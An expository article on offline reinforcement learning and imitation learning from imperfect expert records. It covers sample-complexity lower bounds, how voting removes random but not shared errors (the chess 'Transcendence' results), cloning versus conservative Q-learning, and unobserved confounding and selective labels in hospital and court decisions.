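A learner that could experiment on the lock would also find the combination in about 20 runs, because it would see when a run reached the dead end and could work out one position at a time. But experimenting helps this much only if the learner can observe partial progress. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on hard problems, analyses a lock where the learner sees only a final reward of 0 or 1. For at least one 20-step combination, even after 100,000 runs with its own changing policy, the learner would still get at least 0.90 less reward on average than the best policy.

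### Good experts and uneven habits

Xiao and colleagues prove that an exponential number of runs can be needed even when the experts are already skilled. For any behaviour policy, there are problems in which it is within 2ε of the best policy, but halving that gap still requires exponentially many runs.

In the lock example, a policy that acts at random gets almost no reward, and the best policy gets at most 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the random policy is already within 0.02 of the best. To get within 0.01, the learner still has to find out whether the combination gives a reward. The smaller reward is harder to detect, so the minimum number of runs for 20 steps rises from 21 million to about 2.1 billion.

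These results are compatible with the success of cautious methods on expert data, because the guarantees for those methods assume that the data cover a good policy, and in the lock they barely do. Xiao and colleagues criticise the field's benchmarks, finding that promising results almost always came from data produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. The noise provides trials of alternatives close to good behaviour. Records from equally good experts who hardly ever vary their choices lack such trials, so the benchmark results may be too optimistic for them.

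The bound gets worse if the behaviour policy favours some actions. The worst-case lock is then one whose combination consists of the actions the policy takes least often, and the factor A for each step becomes one divided by the probability of the rarest action. The table gives the average number of runs needed for one success when there are two actions.

| Steps in the combination | Both actions equally common | Right action taken 10% of the time |
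|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10²⁰ |

Choosing actions uniformly at random is therefore the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the problem and must fix the policy in advance, but few hospitals would accept it.

### When the exponential cost disappears

The theorem describes the worst case, and most real problems are not like locks. A wrong dose early in a treatment usually makes the patient somewhat worse off, but later decisions still matter. Xiao and colleagues stress that the problem is tractable if the horizon or the number of states is small.

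The hospital's record has one decision per patient, so there is no sequence to guess and only the counts for each action matter. With two decisions and three treatments, there are only nine sequences, and choosing treatments at random would cover any policy with a concentrability coefficient of at most 9. In problems with no horizon, where the score is the long-run average reward, the worst-case requirement is infinite because the only reward may be reachable only through a transition of arbitrarily small probability.

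A small number of states helps because the shortest route to a state never passes through the same state twice. With five states and deterministic transitions, the route has at most four steps. If there are two actions, a run that picks actions uniformly at random follows this route with probability at least 1/16, however long the horizon is.

Large problems may also have structure that makes their policies easier to cover. Jiang and Xie describe a system with two actions that always returns to the same state. The number of possible action sequences doubles with every step, but they all pass through that one state, so data from randomly chosen actions cover every policy with a coefficient of 2. They also describe low-rank problems, in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and action through only d numbers. For such problems with A actions, some dataset covers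 all policies with a coefficient of at most A × d. With two actions and d = 5, that is 10, even if there are millions of states. Collecting such data may require a mixture of policies chosen with knowledge of the environment, which is not possible for someone who only has an existing record.

### Good coverage of a hidden state

Data that cover every state can still be a poor basis for judging a policy if part of the state is unrecorded and the experts' choices depend on their earlier actions. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs an example where such data are nearly useless for this purpose, with proofs verified in the proof checker Lean.

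An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical in the record. At each step it either holds its lane or passes through one of two gates, each leading to a particular lane. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability ¼ in one lane and ¾ in the other. Two worlds differ only in which lane the agent enters if it holds at the first step. The task is to estimate the value of always holding, which is ¼ in one world and ¾ in the other.

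The behaviour policy takes every action at least a sixth of the time and spends at least a third of its time in each lane. But after passing through a gate, it tends to choose that gate again. Passing through any gate erases the effect of the first step, so only a run that holds throughout is informative. With 24 steps, this happens about once in 22,000 runs.

The best possible estimator needs 43 logged runs to be right 90% of the time when there are four steps, and 143,982 when there are 24. At either length, seven new runs that always hold would be enough, as would four logged runs if each record included the lane after the first step.

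### Limits from approximating values

When states have many features, algorithms usually replace the table of action-values with a model. The model defines a set of candidate functions, such as all linear formulas in the recorded features, and the algorithm searches that set for the right one. Even with a model, the records may not reveal the best policy. Xiao and colleagues show that their bound for discounted problems also holds for linear models, with the number of features in place of the number of states.

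Guarantees for such models depend on conditions about the candidates as well as the data. Three of them are common:

- **Realisability** means that the set of candidates contains the function the algorithm is looking for. This is usually Q*, the action-value function of the best policy.
- **Partial coverage** is another name for single-policy coverage, here of the best policy.
- **Bellman completeness** concerns a calculation that algorithms repeat many times. Take any candidate, and for each state and action add the immediate reward to the expected value of the best next action according to that candidate. The result must also belong to the set.

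Completeness matters because many algorithms fit a sequence of models, each to targets calculated from the previous one. If a target lies outside the set of candidate models, the fit introduces an error that later rounds can amplify. Jiang and Xie cite an example in which this process diverges even with unlimited data. The model in the example has a single adjustable number, and one value of that number gives exactly the right answer. Completeness is also hard to secure with a larger model. Adding candidates never destroys realisability, but it can destroy completeness, because the targets calculated from the new candidates must also lie in the set.

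Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that coverage and realisability are not enough, even in strong forms. In their problems, the data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, and a set of just two candidates contains the value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. Any guarantee based on these two conditions alone must therefore depend on the number of states.

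In the construction by Foster and colleagues, the data include states that no policy can reach, which they call over-coverage. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Real records contain only states that somebody reached, but Foster and colleagues also prove a somewhat weaker result for data from actual policies. With such data, an algorithm needs either a sample that grows with the number of states or one that is exponential in the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

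Adding Bellman completeness solves the problem if the data cover all policies, but expert records seldom do. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that, for general models, Bellman completeness and realisability of Q* are not enough when coverage is only partial.

Their counterexample has three stages:

1. The learner chooses between actions u and v. One pays 1 with probability ½, the other with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is small. The better action leads to a random state in group B, and the worse one to a random state in group A. Both groups are very large.
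2. Each of these middle states has only one action, which pays nothing. It leads from group A to a final state A, and from group B to a final state B.
3. In the final state, the learner chooses x, y or z. Action z pays 1 in state B and 0 in state A. In state A, one of x and y pays 1 and the other −2, but the data contain only z.

The best policy takes the better first action and then z, for a total of 1.5 + Δ on average. The data cover this policy well, with a coefficient of 2. To follow it, the learner must know whether u or v leads to group B.

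The value functions don't help, because every middle state has an optimal value of 1. This includes state A, from which a learner who knew which of x and y was good could earn 1. The difference in the first reward is informative, but detecting it takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01.

The learner could also try to trace where u and v lead, but because the record consists of separate entries, the same middle state would have to appear both as the result of a first action and as the start of a later entry. With S states, such a match is unlikely until the record has about √S entries, or a million entries for a trillion states.

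Without either clue, the learner has to guess the first action. A wrong guess leads to state A, where z gives a reward of 0 and a random choice between x and y gives −0.5 on average. The learner faces the two-worlds problem again at the end of the run, and its safest choice is z. Guessing and then taking z loses about half a point on average, even though the two first rewards differ by only 0.01.

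In this version, keeping each run intact would solve the problem, because each run would show which first action led to which final state. Whoever keeps the records therefore has good reason not to break runs into separate steps. Liu and colleagues also construct a harder version in which even complete runs may not be enough, because the number needed grows with the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ².

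They place the result among earlier ones, some of which are positive:

| Candidate functions include | Bellman completeness | Data cover | Enough for efficient learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value function of every policy | Not assumed | All policies | No |
| Q* | Yes | All policies | Yes |
| The value function of every policy | Yes | The best policy | Yes |
| Q*, in a linear model | Yes | The best policy | Yes |
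| Q*, in a general model | Yes | The best policy | No |

These statements are about guarantees, so a neural network may still learn a good policy from a particular record. But the three conditions in the last row do not ensure that it will, and the record-holder usually cannot verify whether those conditions hold.

Liu and colleagues identify further conditions that restore efficient learning. One is a clear gap between the best action and the next best in every state. In their counterexample, raising Δ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces 1/Δ² from 10,000 to 100. Clinical choices between similar treatments may not have such a gap. Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy departs from a reference policy. With suitable penalties, the required sample grows only as 1/ε², but the algorithm then optimises the penalised score. If a hospital used its doctors' policy as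 the reference and set a heavy penalty, the resulting policy would be close to what the doctors already do.

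## How repeated expert mistakes limit what can be learned

Random errors supply trials of alternatives, and they also tend to cancel when a learner combines many experts' decisions. Systematic errors do neither.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose 11 doctors independently choose between two treatments, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when six or more doctors are wrong about the same patient. With 101 doctors, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

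Now suppose each doctor is still right 70% of the time overall, but most of the mistakes fall in one kind of case. In three quarters of cases, each doctor is right 90% of the time. In the remaining quarter, the doctors share a mistaken belief and are right only 10% of the time. The majority is almost always right in ordinary cases and almost never right in the others, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Adding more doctors does not raise that figure. Voting makes the results worse in cases where the doctors share the mistaken belief. A single doctor picks the right treatment one time in ten in those cases, but a majority of 11 does so only about three times in 10,000.

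Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Two of these doctors choose the same treatment 58% of the time when their errors are independent and 82% of the time when they share the belief, although each doctor is equally accurate in both examples.

A model that imitates experts tends to repeat their most common choice if it always picks the action it rates most likely. When the options were treatments A, B and C, such a model gave every patient A and did slightly worse than the doctors, who used a mix of treatments.

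### Chess models that outplay their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of voting in chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters on human games, drawn from about a billion recorded on the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by playing it 300 times against the chess program Stockfish, set at three levels of strength.

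The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move about as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the rest are split evenly among six bad moves. A model at a temperature of 1 plays the right move 40% of the time, and a model at a temperature near 0 plays it nearly every time.

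Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy of a group of experts cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, the copy beats the best expert exactly when always taking the group's most common choice would. It can also beat a single expert, if that expert usually acts optimally and otherwise picks an action completely at random. A company with records from one skilled but distractible operator could benefit from this.

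In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to about 40%. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some. This fits the idea that weaker players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

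Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model did not improve because a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000 player with random errors added, although a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500 player with such errors. They measured how much players varied their moves in common positions and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits. This supports their explanation but does not establish it, because they could only measure positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle game. If they are right, 1500 players share many of the errors that hold them back, and voting does not remove shared errors. They also caution that removing random errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

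### Shared misconceptions and specialist knowledge

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The correct answer can still get the most votes from such weak experts because their errors are spread across many wrong answers. With only two treatments to choose from, every error is a vote for the same wrong one, so the majority of such experts would nearly always be wrong.

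Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts on a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a vote may give the wrong answer. A model can still outperform every individual source if those who understand a subject contribute more of the data about it. In their simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but tended to write about the ones they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

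Suppose that for a certain condition, specialists choose the right treatment 90% of the time and other doctors 10% of the time. If the specialists see 80% of these patients, 74% of the patients in the record receive the right treatment, and copying the most common choice works. If the specialists see only 20% of them, 26% receive it, and copying the most common choice fails. A hospital could fix this by copying only the specialists, but it would have to know who they are. The fix also would not help if the specialists were wrong too.

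### How mistakes add up or multiply

Experts who sometimes take the right action leave some evidence against their usual mistake. If they take it 10% of the time in a given state, about 500 visits to that state provide 50 examples of the right action, enough to meet the threshold in the audit of the hospital's record.

Now suppose a patient must pass through five such states in a row, and a wrong action in any of them takes the patient off the route for good. As in the combination lock, the chances multiply, so the experts complete the correct sequence only about once in 100,000 episodes. The problem is much less severe if some patients enter the route at later states, perhaps because they arrive at the hospital later in the illness.

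| State | Patients needed for 50 right actions if all start in state 1 | Patients needed if they start in this state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 5,000,000 | 500 |
| Whole route | 5,000,000 | 2,500 |

When patients enter at every state, the data needed for each state adds to the total instead of multiplying it. A learner can find the right action in state 5 from patients who started there, use that result to evaluate the right action in state 4, and work backwards to state 1. No patient needs to have completed the route. Researchers call this stitching because the learner joins good parts of different episodes. It depends on the Markov property, which here means that patients who start in state 4 must have the same prospects as those who reach it from state 3.

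Stitching also requires the learner to take into account that it will correct the later mistakes. Suppose completing the route gives a reward of 1 and leaving it gives 0. If the experts keep acting as before, a patient who receives the right action in state 1 completes the route once in 10,000 times, so the action has an advantage of about 0.0001. If the new policy also takes the right action in the other four states, every such patient completes the route. Kumar and colleagues show that starting from the experts' policy and improving it repeatedly can do much better over long horizons than improving it once, if the experts are far from optimal and the data cover the best policy well enough.

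A good expert's occasional lapses allow comparisons that a consistent mistake does not. Suppose doctors give the right treatment to 950 patients in the same state and the wrong one to 50. If the lapses were unrelated to the patients' condition, the hospital can compare the two groups and confirm that the usual treatment is better. If the doctors give all 1,000 patients the wrong treatment, the hospital has no second group for comparison. Comparisons are therefore easier to find where the doctors are mostly right than where they most need correcting. The careless expert that Sharma and colleagues simulated still takes a different action on about a tenth of visits to the faulty squares, but a doctor who strictly follows a mistaken protocol never does.

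### Copying experts and learning from rewards

Behavioural cloning reproduces experts' consistent mistakes because it does not use the outcomes that might reveal them. Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards, so it can learn to choose a rare action that turned out well.

Kumar and colleagues compare the two approaches by how far each may fall short of the best policy. Their reward-based learner is conservative, or pessimistic. With S states, a horizon of H steps, N entries and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the bounds are, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

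Behavioural cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

Conservative offline reinforcement learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

C* is again the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. More entries shrink every term except (C* − 1)H/2. The table gives the bounds for 100 states and a horizon of 20 steps.

| Entries | Cloning, C* = 1 | Conservative, C* = 1 | Cloning, C* = 1.02 | Conservative, C* = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
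| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 200,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 20 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With perfect expert data (C* = 1), using rewards gives no worst-case advantage over cloning beyond logarithmic factors. Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case any learner loses at least on the order of SH/N, and cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes from states missing from the record, where a learner has to guess whether or not it uses rewards.

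With slightly imperfect experts, the bound for cloning never falls below 0.20, while the conservative bound keeps shrinking with more data. A C* of 1.02 describes very good experts, who take the best policy's action at least 98% of the time in any state they reach as often as that policy does. On the five-state route, where every patient starts in state 1, C* is on the order of 100,000. If the experts never take the right action, C* is infinite and the conservative bound guarantees nothing. Learning from rewards therefore removes the fixed loss of cloning only if the experts sometimes act correctly.

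Cloning can also do worse than the experts it copies. Small errors may lead to unfamiliar states, where the model is less accurate and makes further errors (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially. The proof uses two physical systems, each with an expert controller that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner has too little data to tell which system it faces, so any policy that imitates the demonstrations closely destabilises one of the systems.

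### Experiments with expert and noisy data

Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning as the reward-based method in their experiments. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, they compared data from a scripted expert with an equal amount of data, including failed attempts, from a noisy version of that expert. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
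|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data produced much better policies because they included examples of what happens after a departure from the expert's path. This is consistent with a theoretical result that the error bound grows with the square root of the horizon if noisy data cover the states and actions that matter to the best policy. Going from 20 to 80 steps then doubles the bound, whereas the bound for cloning quadruples.

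The results with expert data depended on careful tuning, which Kumar and colleagues did without running further trials on the tasks. Before tuning, conservative Q-learning succeeded 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% of the time on the three tasks, which was no better overall than cloning.

The advantage was also much smaller with human demonstrations. In tests with a simulated robot hand, conservative Q-learning hammered a nail in 78.1% of attempts, compared with 71.0% for cloning, but opened a door in 79.1%, compared with 86.3% for cloning. The methods were nearly equal at handling a pen, and both failed completely at moving a ball. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that imitating human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not.

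Xiao and colleagues' criticism of noisy benchmark data also applies to the robot arm results, because doctors who all follow the same mistaken rule would leave less varied records.

Rewards can help a learner trained on expert data when only a few states are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must grasp it carefully. Cloning trains a learner to match the expert's action in every state, even where the exact choice matters little. A reward-based learner can choose any good enough action in those states. Kumar and colleagues prove that one such learner can then do at least as well as cloning, but they assume that the record includes every action in every state a minimum number of times. The hospital's record does not meet this assumption.

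More varied starting positions in the data may also favour learning from rewards over cloning. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a medium-sized maze. With the standard expert data, tuned conservative Q-learning succeeded 55.9% of the time and cloning 53.2%. With more varied starting positions, the rates were 67.0% and 55.2%.

A simpler way to use rewards is to clone only the episodes with the best outcomes. Kumar and colleagues call this filtered behavioural cloning and note that it can reduce C* by removing bad episodes, but leaves less data. It would do little for the hospital, where most patients received A and so most of those who recovered did too. In the original example, keeping only the patients who recovered lowers A's share from 89% to 87%. A model that copied the new mix would cure about 62.1% of patients instead of 61.7%, and one that copied the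 most common choice would still give everyone A.

### Learning from demonstrators of mixed quality

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an imitator cannot improve on the expert without a reward or some other correcting signal. This holds for mistakes that all the experts share, but not for random errors, since the chess models surpassed the players by learning to predict game records. Several recent methods add a signal from outside the demonstrations.

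Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the learner expert data but also let it act and collect rewards. The data contain the states an expert passed through but not the actions the expert took, so the learner infers each action by finding a similar transition in its own experience. It relies less on the expert when it currently estimates that its own action has a higher value than the expert's. In their tests, this produced returns up to 130% higher than those of a standard deep Q-network, which learned by trial and error without an expert. The method cannot work from a fixed record alone, because it needs interaction both to infer the expert's actions and to discover better ones.

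The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes methods that fit a reward function to a ranking of demonstrations from best to worst. The learner then tries to match or surpass the best demonstration. A hospital could ask senior doctors to rank past treatment courses, but if those doctors share their colleagues' mistaken belief, the fitted reward will favour the mistake.

**Differences in expertise.** Unlabelled demonstrations can still contain information about quality if some demonstrators are better than others and the record identifies who made each decision. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each demonstrator's decisions as a mixture of good and bad ones in unknown proportions. Suppose one demonstrator makes good decisions 90% of the time and another 10%, and both supply equal amounts of data. Then 90% of the good decisions come from the better demonstrator.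 A model that learns to predict who made each decision can therefore separate the good decisions from the bad ones.

The model still cannot identify which group is good, because it fits the data equally well with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few decisions. They used five in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. The learner then trains in the environment, using the estimated quality of each decision as its reward.

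They tested the method on simulated robots, with 5,000 decisions from each of six demonstrators. On a four-legged robot, with demonstrators who made good decisions between 10% and 90% of the time, the method scored 6,085. Cloning all the data scored 1,342, hardly more than the 1,266 scored by the policy that supplied the bad decisions. When all six demonstrators made good decisions only 5% to 15% of the time, the method still scored 5,932.

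Separating good decisions from bad ones was harder when the demonstrators had similar skill. On a two-legged walking robot, only 43% of the decisions that the method first labelled as good were good. Further training, which used the learner's own attempts, raised this to 92%. On the four-legged robot, the score fell from 5,932 to 3,316 when the method did not relabel decisions during this training. A method that learns only from records would not have these attempts to use. If all the demonstrators are equally skilled, their identities provide no information about the quality of their decisions.

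These tests also made the problem easier than it would be in a hospital. Every demonstrator mixed the same good policy with the same bad one, so the data always included good decisions. If the best and worst doctors all give treatment A in a certain state, knowing which doctor made the decision does not help to judge A. If the better doctors give A more consistently, the method would tend to rate it as good even when it is a mistake.

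A written critique of an action can contain more detail than a score. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates short critiques that describe progress on the task, judge the action, and suggest a correction. It then trains a language model to produce these critiques from states and actions, including poor actions. During training, the policy is penalised if the language model assigns a lower probability to the critique of the expert's action when given the policy's action than when given the expert's.

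In a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, cloning from a small set of expert demonstrations succeeded 54.8% of the time, and adding critiques raised this to 80.4%. Two offline reinforcement learning methods succeeded 10.0% and 56.8% of the time. They had to learn from scores derived from the critiques, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with true rewards.

The benefit depended on accurate comments. Yang and colleagues had generated the original comments with rules they wrote for each task, using measurements such as the distance to an object. Shuffling the comments so that they no longer matched the actions lowered the success rate to 55.6%. The rate was 55.2% with comments by the general-purpose model o4-mini, which agreed with the rules on suggested movements only 18.8% of the time.

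Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the separate set of expert demonstrations with action sequences selected for their favorable critiques. When only about a third of the selected data came from the expert, adding critiques to cloning raised success on the box task from 50.0% to 71.3%. On a block-sweeping task, critiques helped when the selected data were poor, but when 84% of the data came from the expert, plain cloning did better, at 94.7% against 88.0%.

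To use this approach, a hospital would need someone who already knew which treatments were better and so could write correct comments. Recovery rates do not depend on such judgments. In the original example, 100 patients received B, so the recovery rates are evidence that B is better than A even if every doctor would rank A first.

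## Telling an expert's mistake from knowledge missing in the records

Recovery rates are good evidence about two treatments only if the patients who received them were alike, apart from recorded differences that the analysis adjusts for. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians often choose treatments using what they see and what patients tell them, which electronic records usually omit. Missing information that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder, and it can make a sound decision look like a mistake.

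### A treatment that looks better but is worse

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in a hospital's records. The doctors can see that half are robust and half are frail, but they do not write this down. Treatment A works better than B for both groups, but B is easier on the patient, so the doctors sometimes choose it for people who are likely to do well anyway.

| | 500 robust patients | 500 frail patients | All 1,000 |
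|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate with A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| True success rate with B | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Successes among patients given A | 256 of 320 | 192 of 480 | 448 of 800 (56%) |
| Successes among patients given B | 126 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 132 of 200 (66%) |

Treatment B lowers every patient's chance of success by ten percentage points compared with A. In the log, however, treatment succeeded for 66% of patients on B and 56% of patients on A, because 90% of the patients who received B were robust, compared with 40% of those who received A. Judging by these success rates alone, the doctors seem to be neglecting the better treatment, but giving everyone B would lower the hospital's overall success rate from 58% to 50%.

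A count threshold, which allows a change only where an action has enough entries, does not detect this error because 200 patients received B. A larger record would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. With 1,000 patients, a standard 95% confidence interval for B's apparent benefit runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. With 100,000 patients, it runs from 9.3 to 10.7 points, although the true effect is −10 points.

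The same log could come from a hospital whose patients really are all alike. In that hospital, B would be the better treatment, the doctors' preference for A would be a systematic error, and switching everyone to B would raise the success rate from 58% to 66%. We couldn't tell the two hospitals apart from this kind of data, however much of it we had.

The hospital could correct the bias if it had a record of frailty. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) gives an exact correction, which weights each outcome by the overall probability of the chosen action divided by its probability given the hidden information. Doctors give B to 20% of all patients, but to 36% of robust patients and 4% of frail ones. Each robust patient on B therefore gets a weight of 20/36, and each frail one a weight of 20/4. The two groups then count equally, and the weighted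 success rate for B is 50%, its true value. Without a record of frailty, the hospital cannot calculate these weights or estimate the bias.

Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known example of confounding. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study that found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took it. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because it dangerously increased the incidence of the disease. Confounding can also hide a benefit. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, it may look less effective than it is.

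*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. A standard evaluation suggested that a learned policy for preventing blood clots outperformed the physicians' decisions. Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration made the apparent gain larger and statistically significant (p = 0.0002). But the end-of-treatment reward was confounded, and removing that confounding more than eliminated the gain.

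### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many records, the expert's decision also determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) give examples from courts, banks and employers in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime or miss a court date only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends the money. This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict.

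Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients for a condition and 60 tests are positive. The number of patients with the condition could be anywhere from 60 to 760. A model trained on the tested patients might predict a 20% rate for the other 700, but the doctors may have left them untested because they looked healthier in person.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines the same problem in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. Testing a model only on patients with observed outcomes can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy for the rest.

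### Emergency doctors and heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for mistakes in heart-attack testing despite both problems. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital. Doctors tested for blocked coronary arteries in 2.9% of these visits, either with a stress test or by inserting an instrument into the arteries. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

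They trained a model to predict positive results from 16,405 features available when the patient arrived, such as age, earlier diagnoses and the main symptom. They used the model to find groups of patients where mistakes were likely, then checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming the doctor was wrong whenever the model disagreed.

Over-testing was the easier mistake to establish because tested patients have results. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life saved, below a common limit of $150,000. But for the 20% of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost $1,352,466. Overall, 62% of tests exceeded the limit.

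Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the others. If the model was right, 2,738 of the untested high-risk patients would have tested positive, about ten times as many as the tests had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Where electrocardiograms were available, they added them to the model, and its risk estimate fell for 97.5% of patients. The doctors had therefore used relevant information that the main model lacked.

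The researchers looked at whether untested patients died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, which they could observe without a test. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among eligible untested patients overall but 15.6% in the small group with the highest predicted risk. If doctors had known that the patients in this group were safe, the group's rate should have been low.

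Doctors might have recognised the risk but thought treatment would not help these patients. However, many of the patients had not even received an electrocardiogram, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order whenever they suspect a heart problem. Among the highest-risk untested patients who had no electrocardiogram, 4.3% had a serious event.

Differences between hospital shifts provided more direct evidence. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which team they met. The researchers compared patients across shifts, adjusting for hour, day, time of year and predicted risk. If doctors on low-testing shifts had withheld tests only from patients who would not benefit, the extra testing on other shifts should not have improved survival.

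More testing had no significant effect on patients overall. But among those at highest risk, one-year mortality was about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least. This supports the conclusion that doctors were missing patients who would have benefited from testing.

The size of the effect is harder to trust. On a Monday evening, for example, a patient at highest risk had a 19.9% chance of a test in the top tenth of shifts and a 16.8% chance in the bottom tenth. If the difference in testing was only about three points, nearly every additional test would have had to prevent a death. The true difference in testing may have been larger, or high-testing teams may have given better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue against better care as the explanation because lower-risk patients did not benefit from high-testing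 shifts. The comparison also gives no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

The errors had a recognisable pattern. A model with 49 features best predicted whom doctors would test, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Financial incentives could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why they also miss people at high risk.

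### Judges in New York

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when a researcher can call such decisions mistakes. He studies judges' pretrial release decisions, which in New York are meant to depend only on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. By his definition, a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted preferences, private information and accurate beliefs about risk can explain the judge's choices.

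Without further assumptions, nobody can show that a judge meets this definition. If preferences may depend on every recorded feature, a researcher can generally find some set of preferences that explains the decisions. If every detained defendant might have failed to appear, the judge may simply have known whom to detain. Rambachan therefore makes two assumptions:

- Some recorded features, such as earlier failures to appear, affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds each kind of error.
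- The failure rate that detained defendants would have had is below some known limit.

His test checks whether a judge has ranked defendants in the wrong order. Whatever private information judges have, they should detain only the people whose risk is above some cut-off. Within every type of defendant, average risk should therefore be below the cut-off among those released and above it among those detained. If released defendants of one type fail to appear in court more often than detained defendants of another type possibly could have, the judge has made a mistake.

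The upper limit on the failure-to-appear rate for detained defendants comes from comparing judges who receive similar cases. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 out of 100 defendants of a certain type, and six fail to appear. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and nine fail to appear. Even if the ten whom the lenient judge detained would all have failed to appear, the total would be 19 out of 100. Six of the defendants the strict judge released failed to appear, so at most 13 of the 40 whom that judge detained would have, or 32.5%. If the strict judge releases defendants of another type and 40% of them fail to appear, the judge has ranked the two types wrongly.

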